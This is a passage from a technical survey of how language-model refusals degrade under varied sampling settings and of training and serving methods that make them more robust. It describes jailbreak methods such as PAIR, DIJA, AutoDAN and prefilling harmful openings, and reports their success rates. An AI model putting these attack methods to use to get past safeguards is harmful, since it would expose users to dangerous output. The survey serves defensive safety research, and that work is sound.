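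Jeung and colleagues tested three models on 160 harmful requests from HarmBench, disguised in several ways. PAIR rewords a request repeatedly, and DIJA gives the model a harmful text with blanks to fill in. For LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model, the shares of successful attempts were:

| Order of filling | PAIR, before | PAIR, after A2D | DIJA, before | DIJA, after A2D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 71.3% | 22.5% | 81.3% | 1.3% |
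| Right to left | 76.9% | 8.8% | 79.4% | 0.6% |
| Most confident first | 76.3% | 12.5% | 83.1% | 1.3% |
| Lowest entropy first | 75.0% | 9.4% | 84.4% | 0.6% |
| Random | 73.1% | 18.1% | 76.9% | 1.3% |

The training helped under all five orders, which shows that a large improvement can hold across settings. But the untrained model was about equally unsafe under every order, so the experiment doesn't show that training can repair a model that is safe under one setting and unsafe under another. The remaining risk depended on the order, since PAIR succeeded about two and a half times as often when the model generated from left to right as from right to left, a difference too large to attribute to chance with 160 requests.

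A comparison in the same paper suggests why A2D worked. Jeung and colleagues also trained LLaDA on ordinary refusals, again with random gaps. The average success rate over five kinds of attack fell only from 60.2% to 51.5%, compared with 6.8% for A2D. The ordinary training showed the model many incomplete refusals but no incomplete harmful answers. Varying the generation conditions seems to help much more if the training also includes the harmful partial answers those conditions can produce. A preference method trained on pairs of safe and harmful answers reduced the rate to 21.6%, but on another model, LLaDA-1.5, it did hardly better than ordinary refusal training.

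A2D varied neither temperature nor truncation, and most language models write from left to right. Jeung and colleagues also adapted the method to two left-to-right models, training them to end the text after a harmful opening, much as safety recovery examples train a model to refuse after one. Average attack success fell from 27.4% to 4.1% for Qwen-2.5-7B and from 33.8% to 15.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. The trial was small and did not test a range of generation settings, and the success rate of the PAIR attack on Qwen hardly changed, from 11.9% to 11.3%.

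### Cost, over-refusal and missing settings

Varying the settings takes no extra computation per response, since the developer can divide the same number of samples among them. The computational burden comes from the number of samples, because training has to draw new responses each time the model changes. A high temperature reduces that number. For failures that occur once in a million responses at temperature 1, finding ten on average takes ten million responses at that temperature and 10,000 at temperature 2. Those 10,000 can be spread over a thousand prompts, with ten responses each, if the model generalizes from the failures it produces. A developer could reduce the computation further by training a separate sampler to find bad outputs, or by storing harmful answers as A2D does. Each training step of A2D took the same computation as ordinary supervised training, and a third as much as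 the preference method.

Over-refusal is harder to rule out. Training against increasingly rare compliant openings may also suppress "Sure" in response to harmless requests, especially ones that sound dangerous. The natural remedy is to include such requests in training under the same range of settings and reward helpful answers. The results for A2D, which trained on safe answers alongside the harmful ones, are fairly reassuring. The trained models answered all the harmless requests in XSTest, a benchmark designed to provoke needless refusals. On the 70 longest harmless requests from OR-Bench, another such benchmark, LLaDA's compliance fell from 55.7% to 47.1% and LLaDA-1.5's rose from 45.7% to 54.3%, a change of six requests in each case. Training on ordinary refusals instead lowered compliance to 25.7% and 28.6%, respectively. None of these results test whether a model becomes too cautious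 at high temperatures, where a user is already more likely to get an unusual response.

No training mix can include every setting. Training at the highest temperature in the mix provides much of the protection at lower ones, because a score gap wide enough for temperature 2 is more than wide enough for any lower temperature. It provides less protection at higher temperatures. If training stops when the complying start has a probability of 0.1% at temperature 2, that start has a probability of 1% at temperature 3. Truncation can also hide failures at the same temperature. A developer who samples at temperature 2 with min-p 0.1 may never see a complying start that a user gets at temperature 2 with top-p 0.95. The mix can't include the number of samples, because training can only lower the probability of failure in each one.

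It is still unknown whether safety carries over to settings outside the training mix. The safety-trained models of Chen and colleagues still became more harmful at high temperatures, but their training did not deliberately vary the settings. A fair test would be to train one model on responses drawn under varied settings and another on the same number of responses drawn at temperature 1, then compare them under settings not used to train either. The second model is needed because other kinds of extra safety training can also help. For example, Qi and colleagues made Llama 2 much more resistant to a sweep of settings by training it to recover from harmful openings, without varying the settings.

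## Training the model to refuse after a bad start

Diverse-generation training tries to make the model depart from a refusal less often under every setting. A developer can also train the model to return to refusing after it departs. Qi and colleagues proposed this in June 2024, after finding that safety training had mostly changed the first few tokens of a response in Llama 2 and Gemma, open models from Meta and Google. If only the opening is safe, one unlucky token sampled there can lead to a complete harmful answer.

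### Evidence that refusals depend on the opening

Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained models with their base models, the versions that developers had not yet trained to follow instructions or refuse. They took 330 harmful requests from a benchmark called HEx-PHI and had a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo without working safeguards write a harmful answer to each. For request x and answer h, they computed at every position t

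D_t = KL( π_aligned(· | x, h_1 … h_(t−1)) ‖ π_base(· | x, h_1 … h_(t−1)) )

which measures how differently the two models predict the next token after the same text. The divergence was large for the first few tokens and much smaller after that. Once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model predicted its continuation much as the base model did.

KL divergence shows that two distributions differ but not which one is safer, as the published version of the paper (2025) notes. The decline may also have little to do with safety, since other researchers had seen it on ordinary text. As a passage gets longer, fewer next words are plausible, so any two competent models should agree more.

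In a second, more convincing experiment, Qi and colleagues put a refusal phrase at the start of a base model's response, let the model continue, and counted harmful responses.

| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The safety-trained versions scored 0% and 2.1% with no opening supplied, so a five-word opening brought the base models close to the same level. Text that begins as a refusal usually continues as one, and a base model learns this from ordinary writing. Safety training can therefore produce good test results just by making a few stock phrases very likely. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its responses to 96.1% of the requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

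Llama-2-7B-Chat gave a harmful response 42.1% of the time when researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, compared with 0% when it wrote its own opening.

Qi and colleagues suggest that ordinary training data leaves this gap because people don't naturally write examples that start to help and then refuse. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds that even a full-length refusal teaches little after its opening, because its later tokens are already predictable from the earlier ones. This explanation fits the base-model result. In *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) instead attribute the gap to weaker training gradients at later positions.

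### Newer models

Bach and colleagues repeated the divergence measurement on Llama 3.1 8B and found the same pattern, with values of about 1.8 at early positions and 0.5 at later ones. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, supplied harmful openings to models including OpenAI's gpt-oss. After 25 tokens, refusal rates on AdvBench fell from nearly 100% to below 10%. Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant, but it still refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens. These rates may be somewhat too low, because the researchers looked for stock refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens and would have missed refusals that came later or used other words.

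A tester can supply an opening that the model would almost never write itself, so these experiments show what happens after a bad start but not how often sampling produces one.

The first-tokens account does not fit every newer design. Ma and colleagues' models assess a request and write down a decision before replying. Versions with and without safety training diverged throughout the assessment, most strongly around the decision, and the difference then faded. Safety training had still concentrated on the part of the response that determines the outcome, but that part comes later in these models.

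### Safety recovery examples

A safety recovery example consists of a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. The model sees the request followed by the first k tokens of the harmful answer, and learns to continue with the refusal. The result reads oddly, since the refusal can begin in the middle of a sentence. Qi and colleagues minimised

α · E[−log π(r | x, h_1 … h_k)] + (1 − α) · E[−log π(y′ | x′)]

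Here x′ is an ordinary instruction and y′ is the original model's answer, as in the ordinary-task loss described earlier. The harmful tokens serve only as context, so the model is never trained to write them.

Half the time k was 0, which made the example a plain refusal, and otherwise k was a random number from 1 to 100. The researchers used only 256 triplets and started from Llama-2-7B-Chat because they did not have Meta's original training data. That model wrote the refusals, and a copy whose safety training the researchers had undone wrote the harmful answers. Each batch held 16 safety examples and 64 ordinary ones, so ten passes through the triplets took about 160 updates.

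A calculation shows why this could help at high temperatures. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model has a 0.1% chance of starting to comply and then a 95% chance of continuing, decided at a single later token. The total chance of a harmful answer is about 0.1%. At temperature 2 the two chances become 3.1% and 81%, and the total rises to 2.5%. Suppose instead that after a bad start the model has a 90% chance, at temperature 1, of returning to a refusal at each of the next five tokens. At temperature 2 that chance falls to 75%, but the model gives a harmful answer only if it fails to return at all five tokens, so the total is about 0.003%. This assumes two options at each token and a model that keeps refusing once it returns.

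In the experiment, recovery depended on the length of the openings in the training data. The table shows the share of harmful responses by number of supplied tokens, for the original model and for versions trained on openings of up to 5, 25 or 100 tokens.

| Tokens supplied | Original | Up to 5 | Up to 25 | Up to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 3.0% | 0.9% | 2.8% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 30.6% | 6.4% | 3.4% |
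| 40 | 57.0% | 41.8% | 15.2% | 4.5% |
| 160 | 47.9% | 40.0% | 22.7% | 6.7% |

The protection extends somewhat beyond the length of the harmful openings used in training, then fades. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues saw the same pattern in a Gemma 2 9B model with recovery training. After 500 harmful tokens, it refused between 47% and 61% of the time, depending on the benchmark, while the original model almost never refused. For sampling, refusing after shorter harmful openings matters more, because a model that has written 500 harmful tokens has already done most of the damage.

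### Results under varied settings

Qi and colleagues then tested the model trained on openings of up to 100 tokens with Huang and colleagues' sweep of 49 generation settings. They drew one response per setting and judged each prompt by its most harmful response. The share of prompts with a harmful response fell from 54.9% to 11.3% on HEx-PHI and from 84.3% to 1.0% on MaliciousInstruct, the benchmark from the original sweep. These figures are averages over three runs that differed little, and they are the same in the 2024 and published versions of the paper.

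These are large improvements, but the figures combine the effect of the settings with the effect of drawing 49 responses. If every prompt and setting carried the same risk, a 1.6% chance of harm per response would be enough to produce the 54.9%. The corresponding chance after training is 0.24%. Because only the worst response counts, the results don't show which settings became safer. The sweep included no temperature above 1.

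The model lost little usefulness. On AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers to those of an older OpenAI model, its score fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The score was slightly lower, at 48.7%, when every safety example had a harmful opening. The published version adds five benchmarks, including school mathematics, where accuracy went from 25.5% to 25.2%, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where it went from 46.3% to 46.6%.

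These benchmarks barely measure needless refusals of requests that merely sound dangerous. In Zhang, Estornell and colleagues' tests, recovery training left Gemma 2's needless refusals on XSTest almost unchanged, at 12.8% compared with 14.0%, but increased them for Llama 2. Developers could also train models to correct needless refusals. *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) starts half its training examples with flawed reasoning that leans towards complying with harmful requests or refusing harmless ones, so the model has to learn to correct both mistakes.

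Recovery training also reduced harmful responses to some disguised requests. The rate fell from 65.6% to 19.0% for AdvBench requests with an optimised string of characters attached, and from 82.5% to 53.5% for requests disguised as code. But the training did not help Gemma 2 against AutoDAN, which rewrites prompts automatically. That attack succeeded 94% of the time on the recovery-trained model and 92% on the original.

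### What later fine-tuning undoes

Fine-tuning a model for another purpose can weaken its refusals, and Qi and colleagues found that the first tokens of a response matter here too. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise conversations raised its rate of harmful responses from 1.5% to 23.4%. Penalising changes to the model's predictions, strongly for the first five tokens and weakly afterwards, held the rate to 3.2% and preserved nearly all of the improvement in summaries. When the training data was deliberately harmful, the same penalty reduced the rate from 88.9% to 4.6%, whereas a weak penalty on all tokens left it at 86.2%. A strong penalty on all tokens cut the rate to 0.5%, but the model then learned less from useful training data, and training on school mathematics lowered its accuracy in that subject from 25.5% to 2.1%.

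After fine-tuning on the summarising data without the penalty, the recovery-trained model gave only 2.1% harmful responses. However, the model wrote its own openings in this test. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues instead started the responses with 100 harmful tokens, and found that 50 steps of ordinary instruction training cut a recovery-trained Gemma 2's refusals from 90% to 10%. Fine-tuning can therefore remove a model's ability to recover from a harmful opening while leaving its usual openings intact, and a test with greedy decoding would probably not reveal the loss.

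### Depth or extra safety data

Qi and colleagues' model became safer under varied generation settings, although they never trained it on them. They attribute this to the depth of the safety training, which now affected later tokens as well. But the model also received extra safety data, including plain refusals, which might have made its openings more reliable without teaching it to recover from bad ones.

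The missing control is a model trained on the same 256 requests and refusals, with the same ordinary instructions, but no harmful openings. Qi and colleagues varied the share of safety examples with a harmful opening from 25% to 100%. A share of 0% would have been the control, but for "no augmentation" they reported the figures of the original model, which had received no extra training.

Plain refusals may not have been enough. The original model wrote them, so it already gave them a high probability and had little to learn from them. The comparison of opening lengths also held the amount of safety data fixed, and the models trained on longer openings recovered much better. But that comparison used supplied openings, not varied generation settings. Learning to refuse after a bad start may also make a model less likely to start badly, in which case the better results under sampling would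 not depend on recovery.

In *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B on the same safety data with and without harmful openings. The versions trained with harmful openings were much more resistant to supplied openings. The benefit was smaller with DPO than with supervised training, which the researchers attribute to DPO's weakness at raising the probability of the refusal itself. They did not vary the generation settings.

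*Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing the generation settings. The researchers trained models to produce a special reset token after a bad start and then answer again. The software discarded everything generated before the token. The comparison models learned from the same safety and general data, without resets. The researchers tested both on 1,033 harmful prompts, with greedy decoding and at temperature 1.

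| Model | Training | Unsafe, greedy | Unsafe, T = 1 | At least one unsafe in ten, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Ordinary | 10.8% | 25.2% | over 80% |
| Gemma-2-2B | With resets | 6.1% | 7.6% | 39% |
| Llama-3-8B | Ordinary | 5.2% | 14.4% | 66% |
| Llama-3-8B | With resets | 1.5% | 2.8% | 16% |

Sampling raised the unsafe rate by 14.4 percentage points for the ordinary Gemma model but by only 1.5 for the reset-trained one. For Llama, the increases were 9.2 and 1.3 points. Extra safety data can't explain the difference, because the underlying data was the same. A second attempt alone can't explain it either, because the ordinary models were still less safe than the reset-trained ones when the researchers drew two responses and kept the safer one.

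This supports recovery as the explanation, but for a different method. A reset removes the bad start from what the user sees, whereas Qi and colleagues' model leaves it in place. The reset-trained models also used the reset token on about half or more of the harmful prompts, sometimes after a safe start. They began from base versions with much less safety training than Llama-2-7B-Chat, so their ordinary refusals could fail more often.

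Another way to test the role of depth is to increase it without changing the examples. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that putting the training data in a better order suppressed unsafe text at positions 20 to 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO did. If depth protects against changes in settings, models trained this way should also stay safer at high temperatures.

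A direct experiment would train two copies of one model for the same number of updates, one on recovery examples and the other on plain refusals to the same requests. The tester would then sample both under many settings, including temperatures above 1, and split the harmful-response probability into two factors:

h(x, s) = P_s(starts to comply | x) · P_s(ends in harm | x, starts to comply)

Training on plain refusals should mainly lower the first factor, how often responses start to comply, while training on recovery should lower the second, how often those starts lead to harm. If the two models perform equally well under the sweep, the extra safety data was enough. If they start to comply equally often but the recovery-trained model causes harm less often afterwards, depth explains the difference. Estimating the second factor requires many bad starts. If 0.1% of responses start to comply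 at temperature 1, collecting 100 bad starts takes about 100,000 responses. At temperature 2, it takes about 3,300 in the two-token model.

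## Training against a model's worst responses

Diverse-generation training and safety recovery examples change the responses a model learns from. A developer can also change the goal of training so that a model's worst responses count for more than their small number would suggest.

### Why average reward neglects rare harm

Reinforcement learning usually maximises the average reward of sampled responses. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that this directly lowers the probability of a bad response only when the model samples it. Otherwise, the probability falls only indirectly, because other responses become more likely or the model generalises from similar text. As training succeeds, the model samples bad responses less often, so direct corrections become rarer.

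In the simplest algorithm, REINFORCE, each update moves the model's weights in the direction

E_(y ~ π(· | x)) [(r(x, y) − b) · ∇ log π(y | x)]

where ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction that makes response y more likely, and b is a baseline, often the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. Suppose a prompt gets eight responses and all of them are refusals with a reward of 1. Then r − b is zero for every response, and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. If the harmful-response probability is 0.1%, this happens more than 99% of the time.

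More sampling would not fully solve the problem, because the slope of the average reward also shrinks roughly in proportion to p, the probability of complying. Under plain gradient ascent in the two-token model, each tenfold reduction in p takes about ten times as many steps as the one before, even if every step uses the exact average.

The objective also gives a developer little reason to eliminate rare harm. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, eliminating a 0.1% chance of harm raises the average reward by at most 0.001. Raising the reward of every other response by 0.001 would increase the average by about as much. Training on average reward has two weaknesses. It counts harm only in proportion to its frequency, and the model rarely samples the harm it should learn to avoid. Most of the methods below address only the first.

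### InfAlign and the worst of N responses

InfAlign (Balashankar et al., released in December 2024 and presented at ICML in 2025) adapts training to the inference procedure, which is the method used to turn the model's distribution into the responses people get. One such procedure, worst-of-N, draws N responses and keeps the one with the lowest reward, as someone looking for harmful output might do.

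InfAlign maximises a win rate minus the usual KL penalty. To measure the win rate, a tester applies worst-of-N to both the trained model and the starting model, compares the two selected responses, and counts how often the trained model's is better.

Balashankar and colleagues proved that for any inference procedure, some transformed reward makes ordinary RLHF reach this goal. The proof sets the reward to β · log(π*/π_0), where π* is the optimal model, so it doesn't show how to find the reward without already knowing π*. They also derived equations that the optimal model and reward must satisfy, but solving them is infeasible for real language models, so the practical method uses a two-step approximation.

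The first step replaces each reward with a rank. For every training prompt, the developer draws 100 responses from the starting model. A new response that scores higher than 30 of them gets a calibrated reward of 0.30. This makes rewards comparable across prompts, because a reward model's scores may fall in very different ranges for different prompts.

The second step transforms the ranks to suit the procedure. For worst-of-N, the distribution of the surviving response is

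P_worst(y | x) = N · π(y | x) · (1 − C(x, y))^(N−1)

where C(x, y) is the rank of y among the model's own responses, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. With N = 4, the procedure makes the lowest-ranked response four times as likely and a middling one half as likely, and it almost never keeps the best. Training should therefore concentrate on low ranks. In simulations, a good transformation for worst-of-4 was

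Φ(C) = −exp(−10 · C)

which gives −1 at the bottom rank, −0.37 at 0.1 and −0.007 at 0.5. Moving a response from the bottom to a rank of 0.1 gains more than 90 times as much as moving it from the middle to the top.

Balashankar and colleagues tested this on PaLM-2 S, a Google model, with prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness dataset. The model's worst-of-N win rate was up to 5% higher than with the best existing method, and the same exponential transformation worked best. A larger PaLM-2 model judged the responses, and its judgments matched human preferences 77% of the time.

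A win rate shows which model's worst response is better, but not how often either response is harmful, so the gain could come from slightly more polite refusals. The ranks are also too coarse for rare harm, because any response that scores below all 100 reference responses gets a rank of zero. Training therefore can't distinguish a one-in-a-thousand failure from a far worse one-in-a-million failure. A worst-of-4 objective also prepares a model for someone who tries four times, but some people may try thousands of times.

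### Why the ranking method does not cover temperature

The simulations are useful because of a second theorem, which covers procedures such as best-of-N and worst-of-N. These multiply each response's probability by a factor that depends only on its reward rank, then rescale so the probabilities sum to one. Balashankar and colleagues proved that the resulting win rate and KL divergence don't depend on the starting model or the reward model, at least in an idealised setting where no two responses tie. A developer can therefore choose a transformation with a toy model and use it on a real one.

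Temperature does not qualify, because it reweights responses by their probability, not their reward. Suppose a single sampling choice determines the whole response, and two responses are about equally harmful, but one has a probability of 1% and the other 0.01%. A temperature of 2 multiplies the first probability by 10 and the second by 100 before rescaling, even though the two responses rank nearly the same by reward. Top-p and min-p also depend on probability rather than reward.

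The best transformation for temperature 2 would therefore depend on how a particular model divides its probability among the responses to each prompt. InfAlign's first theorem still guarantees that a suitable reward exists, but a toy simulation can't identify it. Top-p adds another difficulty because the general equations require the procedure's output to change smoothly with the model's probabilities, and top-p's output jumps.

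### RePULSe: a second model that looks for failures

Changing the reward doesn't help if the model never samples a failure. Sampling at a higher temperature is one way to find more failures. RePULSe, which Zhao and colleagues published in October 2025, instead trains a second model to produce the first model's bad responses.

The method starts from a target distribution that favours low rewards:

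σ(y | x) ∝ π(y | x) · exp(−γ · r(x, y))

γ sets how strongly σ favours low-reward responses. Suppose a model gives a harmful response 0.1% of the time, and the reward is 0 for harm and 1 for a refusal. With γ = 10, the formula multiplies the odds of harm by about 22,000, so harmful responses make up 96% of σ. σ also depends on π, so it gives more weight to the failures the current model is most likely to produce and changes as the model learns.

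Sampling exactly from σ would require summing over all possible responses, so the second model, called the proposal, learns to approximate σ during the same training run, and weights on its samples correct for the remaining difference. Angell and colleagues similarly use a proposal to measure rare harm. Zhao and colleagues chose a training loss that pushes the proposal to cover every kind of bad response in σ, since training can't directly correct a kind of harm the proposal never produces.

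Each update then combines the usual reinforcement learning with a second term:

E_(y ~ π) [(r(x, y) − b) · ∇ log π(y | x)] − w · E_(y ~ σ) [∇ log π(y | x)]

The second term makes responses drawn from σ less likely, and w sets its strength. In the two-token model with a perfect proposal, this term widens the score gap at a rate of w · (σ_c − p), where σ_c is the share of harmful responses in σ and p is the model's probability of a harmful response. With γ = 10 and p = 0.1%, the rate is about 0.96w, while the ordinary term contributes only 0.001. The second term also weakens eventually as harmful responses become rarer. It falls to half strength when about one in 22,000 responses is harmful, and below that it shrinks in proportion to p.

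The first experiment used responses of only two tokens so that the researchers could calculate the probability of bad output exactly. They trained DistilGPT2, a very small model, to continue "This man is a" and used a toxicity classifier as the reward. They counted a response as bad if it contained any word from a list of mostly swear words. Standard reinforcement learning quickly reduced the probability of these words and then made little further progress. RePULSe kept reducing it and reached a much lower level, with almost the same average reward.

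The larger experiments used SmolLM-135M-Instruct, with responses of up to 20 tokens, and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with responses of up to 100. Both models were trained on a mix of 20,000 ordinary and adversarial prompts. Zhao and colleagues counted a response as bad if the reward model scored it below a low threshold, and measured how often bad responses occurred on new prompts. At low rates of bad output, RePULSe gave a better combination of bad-output rate and average reward (after the KL penalty) than standard methods. It also did better than a version that used the model itself as the proposal, which suggests that learning a separate proposal helped.

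RePULSe needs two sets of samples per step, one from each model, and takes roughly twice the computing time. To make the comparison fair, Zhao and colleagues gave every method the same total number of samples. RePULSe therefore updated the main model half as often as the other methods, but still outperformed them.

That advantage depends on training long enough that extra updates make little difference. The experiments used strong KL penalties, which let training level off sooner. With weaker penalties, RePULSe could beat standard methods when both made two passes through the prompts, but it did far worse than standard methods that made four. The researchers expect RePULSe to outperform them again with much more training, but lacked the computing resources to check.

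They also tested resistance to adversarial prompts by adding an optimised string to each of ten held-out requests and sampling 1,000 responses per request. RePULSe appeared to reduce the share of requests with at least one bad response, though ten requests are too few for a precise comparison.

It is unclear how well the method would work on a large model with good safety training. If the starting model almost never produces harmful text, the proposal has few examples to learn from. A successful proposal is also a risk, because it is a model trained to produce harmful text, and a developer would have to keep it from leaking.

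### Conditional value at risk

Several other methods use a measure from finance called conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average of the worst outcomes. For a risk level α and a random reward R, it is

CVaR_α(R) = E[R | R ≤ q_α]

where q_α is the value at risk, the reward that marks off the worst share α of outcomes. At α = 100%, CVaR is the ordinary average.

Suppose two models each give ten responses to a prompt, and a judge scores each response from 0 (seriously harmful) to 10 (excellent). Model A gets eight 9s, one 8 and one 0. Model B gets six 8s, three 7s and one 6.

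| Responses counted | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 1 (α = 10%) | 0 | 6 |
| Worst 2 (α = 20%) | 4 | 6.5 |
| Worst 5 (α = 50%) | 7 | 7 |
| All 10 (α = 100%) | 8 | 7.5 |

Training on the average favours model A, despite its harmful response. Training on CVaR favours model B at any risk level below 50%.

CVaR gives rare harm more weight but doesn't make it easier to find. If harmless responses earn 1 and harmful ones 0, and the probability p of a harmful response is below the risk level α, then CVaR equals 1 − p/α. A risk level of 10% therefore makes harm count ten times as much. If p is one in a million, a batch of a thousand responses will almost certainly contain no harmful ones, and the worst 10% will be harmless responses with slightly lower scores.

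### Three methods that use the tail

In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) apply CVaR by sampling a batch of responses, scoring them, and updating the model on only the lowest-scoring ones. Early in training, the method uses the whole batch so that the model also learns what good responses look like. It then gradually reduces the share it uses to α.

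The researchers trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews with positive sentiment and internet comments without toxicity. On the most negative review openings, the average sentiment score was −1.16 after ordinary RLHF and −0.44 after risk-averse training, though each figure varied by 0.4 to 0.5 across three training runs. Risk-averse training also raised non-toxicity scores on two sets of toxic openings, from 1.69 to 2.06 and from 2.56 to 2.83, with much less variation. In a single run with the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, it improved the review score from −1.51 to −1.11.

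The tail in these results consists of difficult prompts rather than rare responses. The method ranks responses to different prompts together, so a prompt that leads to toxic text half the time can displace one that does so once in a thousand times. The evaluation also averages scores over the worst prompts. It shows that the model responds better to hostile prompts, but not whether its rare failures on other prompts became rarer.

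Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare whole distributions of harm. They build on Safe RLHF, an earlier method that uses one model to score helpfulness and another to assign each response a cost for harmfulness, and keeps the average cost below a limit. Their method, RAD, instead aims for first-order stochastic dominance, which means that the trained model's cost is no higher than the starting model's at any percentile. Training requires

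∫ w(q) · max(0, Q_start(q) − Q_trained(q)) dq ≥ κ

where Q(q) is the cost at percentile q, w(q) is the weight of that percentile, and κ is the required improvement. Putting all the weight on the worst 10% targets CVaR, while equal weights target the average. The integral counts only percentiles that improved and ignores any that got worse, so meeting the requirement does not guarantee dominance.

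Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B three times with each of several choices of weights, and used the cost model from training to judge responses to new prompts.

| Training | Safe responses |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55% |
| Safe RLHF | 93% |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% |
| RAD, worst 10% (CVaR) | 97% |
| RAD, near the 90th percentile (value at risk) | 88% |

With equal weights, RAD did no better than Safe RLHF, so the improvement seems to come from emphasising the worst responses. The version that concentrated on a single percentile, called value at risk, had the lowest share of safe responses of any RAD version, and its result varied by about 10 points between runs. Value at risk doesn't measure how bad the responses beyond that percentile are.

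The CVaR version had the same trade-off as model B. Its average cost was higher than Safe RLHF's, but its average cost over the worst 10% of responses was lower, and it lost more often on helpfulness. On HarmBench, with GPT-4o-mini as judge, its responses were less harmful than Safe RLHF's in 28.6% of comparisons and more harmful in 24.9%, and the rest were ties. That difference is smaller than the variation between training runs, so the clear advantage on the training benchmark may not carry over to other prompts.

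Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, calculate CVaR separately for each prompt, which is closer to what repeated sampling requires. They also train a single model for many risk levels. The model receives α as an extra input, and a small network uses it to adjust some of the model's weights. Training uses an equivalent formula for CVaR:

CVaR_α(R) = max_η { η − E[max(0, η − R)] / α }

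For model A at α = 20%, the best threshold η is 8. Only the response that scored 0 falls below it, so the average shortfall is 0.8 and CVaR is 8 − 0.8/0.2 = 4, as in the first table. A second network learns to predict the threshold for each prompt and risk level, which avoids sorting responses and discarding most of them.

The main experiments used Pythia-70M, a very small model, and included a task of answering harmful requests safely. Higher scores mean less harm:

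| Training | Worst 20% of responses | Worst 80% |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2.83 | −2.38 |
| Fixed α of 90% | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Fixed α of 10% | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Separate model for each α | 8.58 | 9.21 |
| One risk-conditioned model | 8.54 | 9.19 |

The single adjustable model nearly matched the separately trained ones, even though it was not trained at risk levels of 20% or 80%. It needed 1% more parameters and 8% more training time than a model with a fixed risk level. But the model with a fixed α of 10% was almost as good in both columns, so on this task a developer would lose little by always choosing a strict level. The adjustable model's advantage looked larger for film reviews, where it averaged 0.90 over the worst 80% and the strict model averaged 0.79, although those scores varied by more than 0.2 between runs.

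An adjustable risk level gives whoever runs the model another setting that affects safety. Liu and colleagues warn that someone could deliberately choose a less cautious level, and they recommend that high-stakes services restrict users to a tested range. Safety tests would then have to cover that range as well as the temperatures and truncation rules.

### A different temperature has a different tail

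All these methods improve the worst responses under the distribution used in training, but the worst responses can be very different at another temperature. In the earlier examples, one model had a single complying opening with a probability of 0.1% at temperature 1, and the other had a hundred complying openings with the same total probability. If the opening decides the response, rewards are 1 and 0, and the risk level is 25%, both models have a CVaR of 0.996. At temperature 2 without truncation, the probability of a complying opening rises to 3.1% for the first model and 24% for the second, and their CVaRs fall to 0.88 and 0.04. A developer training on CVaR at temperature 1 would have no reason to prefer the first model.

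If truncation removes every complying opening during training, even the worst responses will be refusals. RePULSe has the same limitation if its target uses the truncated probabilities, because a probability of zero is still zero when multiplied by 22,000.

Reducing harm at temperature 1 also reduces it at higher temperatures, though by less. RePULSe may therefore offer more protection than the CVaR methods if it can keep reducing failures that ordinary sampling rarely finds.

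None of the five papers reports results at other temperatures or truncation rules in its main experiments. InfAlign comes closest, because the number of samples, N, is a generation setting. Balashankar and colleagues varied N from 2 to 32 in a test of best-of-N helpfulness, and transformations designed for N = 2 and N = 4 beat the existing methods at every N. The RAD experiments changed the prompts, and the experiments on risk-conditioned fine-tuning changed the risk level.

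A developer could combine these methods with diverse-generation training by pooling responses from many settings and training on the worst of them. The training would concentrate on whichever settings cause the most harm, and the developer wouldn't have to identify them in advance. But reward models also tend to give nonsense a low score, as Zhao and colleagues found when they set their thresholds. At high temperatures, garbled text could make up most of the lowest-scoring responses, and the model would learn to write more coherently while its harmful responses went largely uncorrected. The developer would have to remove incoherent responses before selecting the worst.

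## Protections added when the model is served

Training has to make harmful responses unlikely under every generation setting someone might use. A company that serves a model can change the software around it so that refusals depend less on the temperature. The software can determine whether to refuse before sampling starts, adjust token probabilities during generation, or check the text with a separate classifier. The company can also stop users from changing the generation settings.

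### Refusal-gated decoding

Howard and colleagues designed refusal-gated decoding for models that run at high temperatures. It finds out whether the model would refuse under greedy decoding, and if so, returns that refusal whatever temperature the user chose. The method has four steps:

1. The software runs the prompt through the model and stores the intermediate results, so that it doesn't have to process the prompt twice.
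2. The model writes a few tokens with greedy decoding. After each one, the software compares the text with a list of known refusal openings.
3. If the text no longer fits any opening on the list, the software discards it, goes back to the stored prompt and samples a fresh response at the user's temperature.
4. If the text does fit, the model finishes the response with greedy decoding and the user gets that refusal.

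Suppose the list contains "I cannot" and "I'm sorry". A first token of "I" fits both, so the model continues. If the next word is "cannot", the user gets a refusal. If it is "think", the software restarts the response using sampling.

The list combines openings from JailbreakBench, a few handwritten ones, and 2 to 20 that the researchers extracted from each model's refusals. The choice between steps 3 and 4 depends only on the prompt, so a fresh sample has exactly the same distribution as it would without the gate, and users can still get varied stories at temperature 2.

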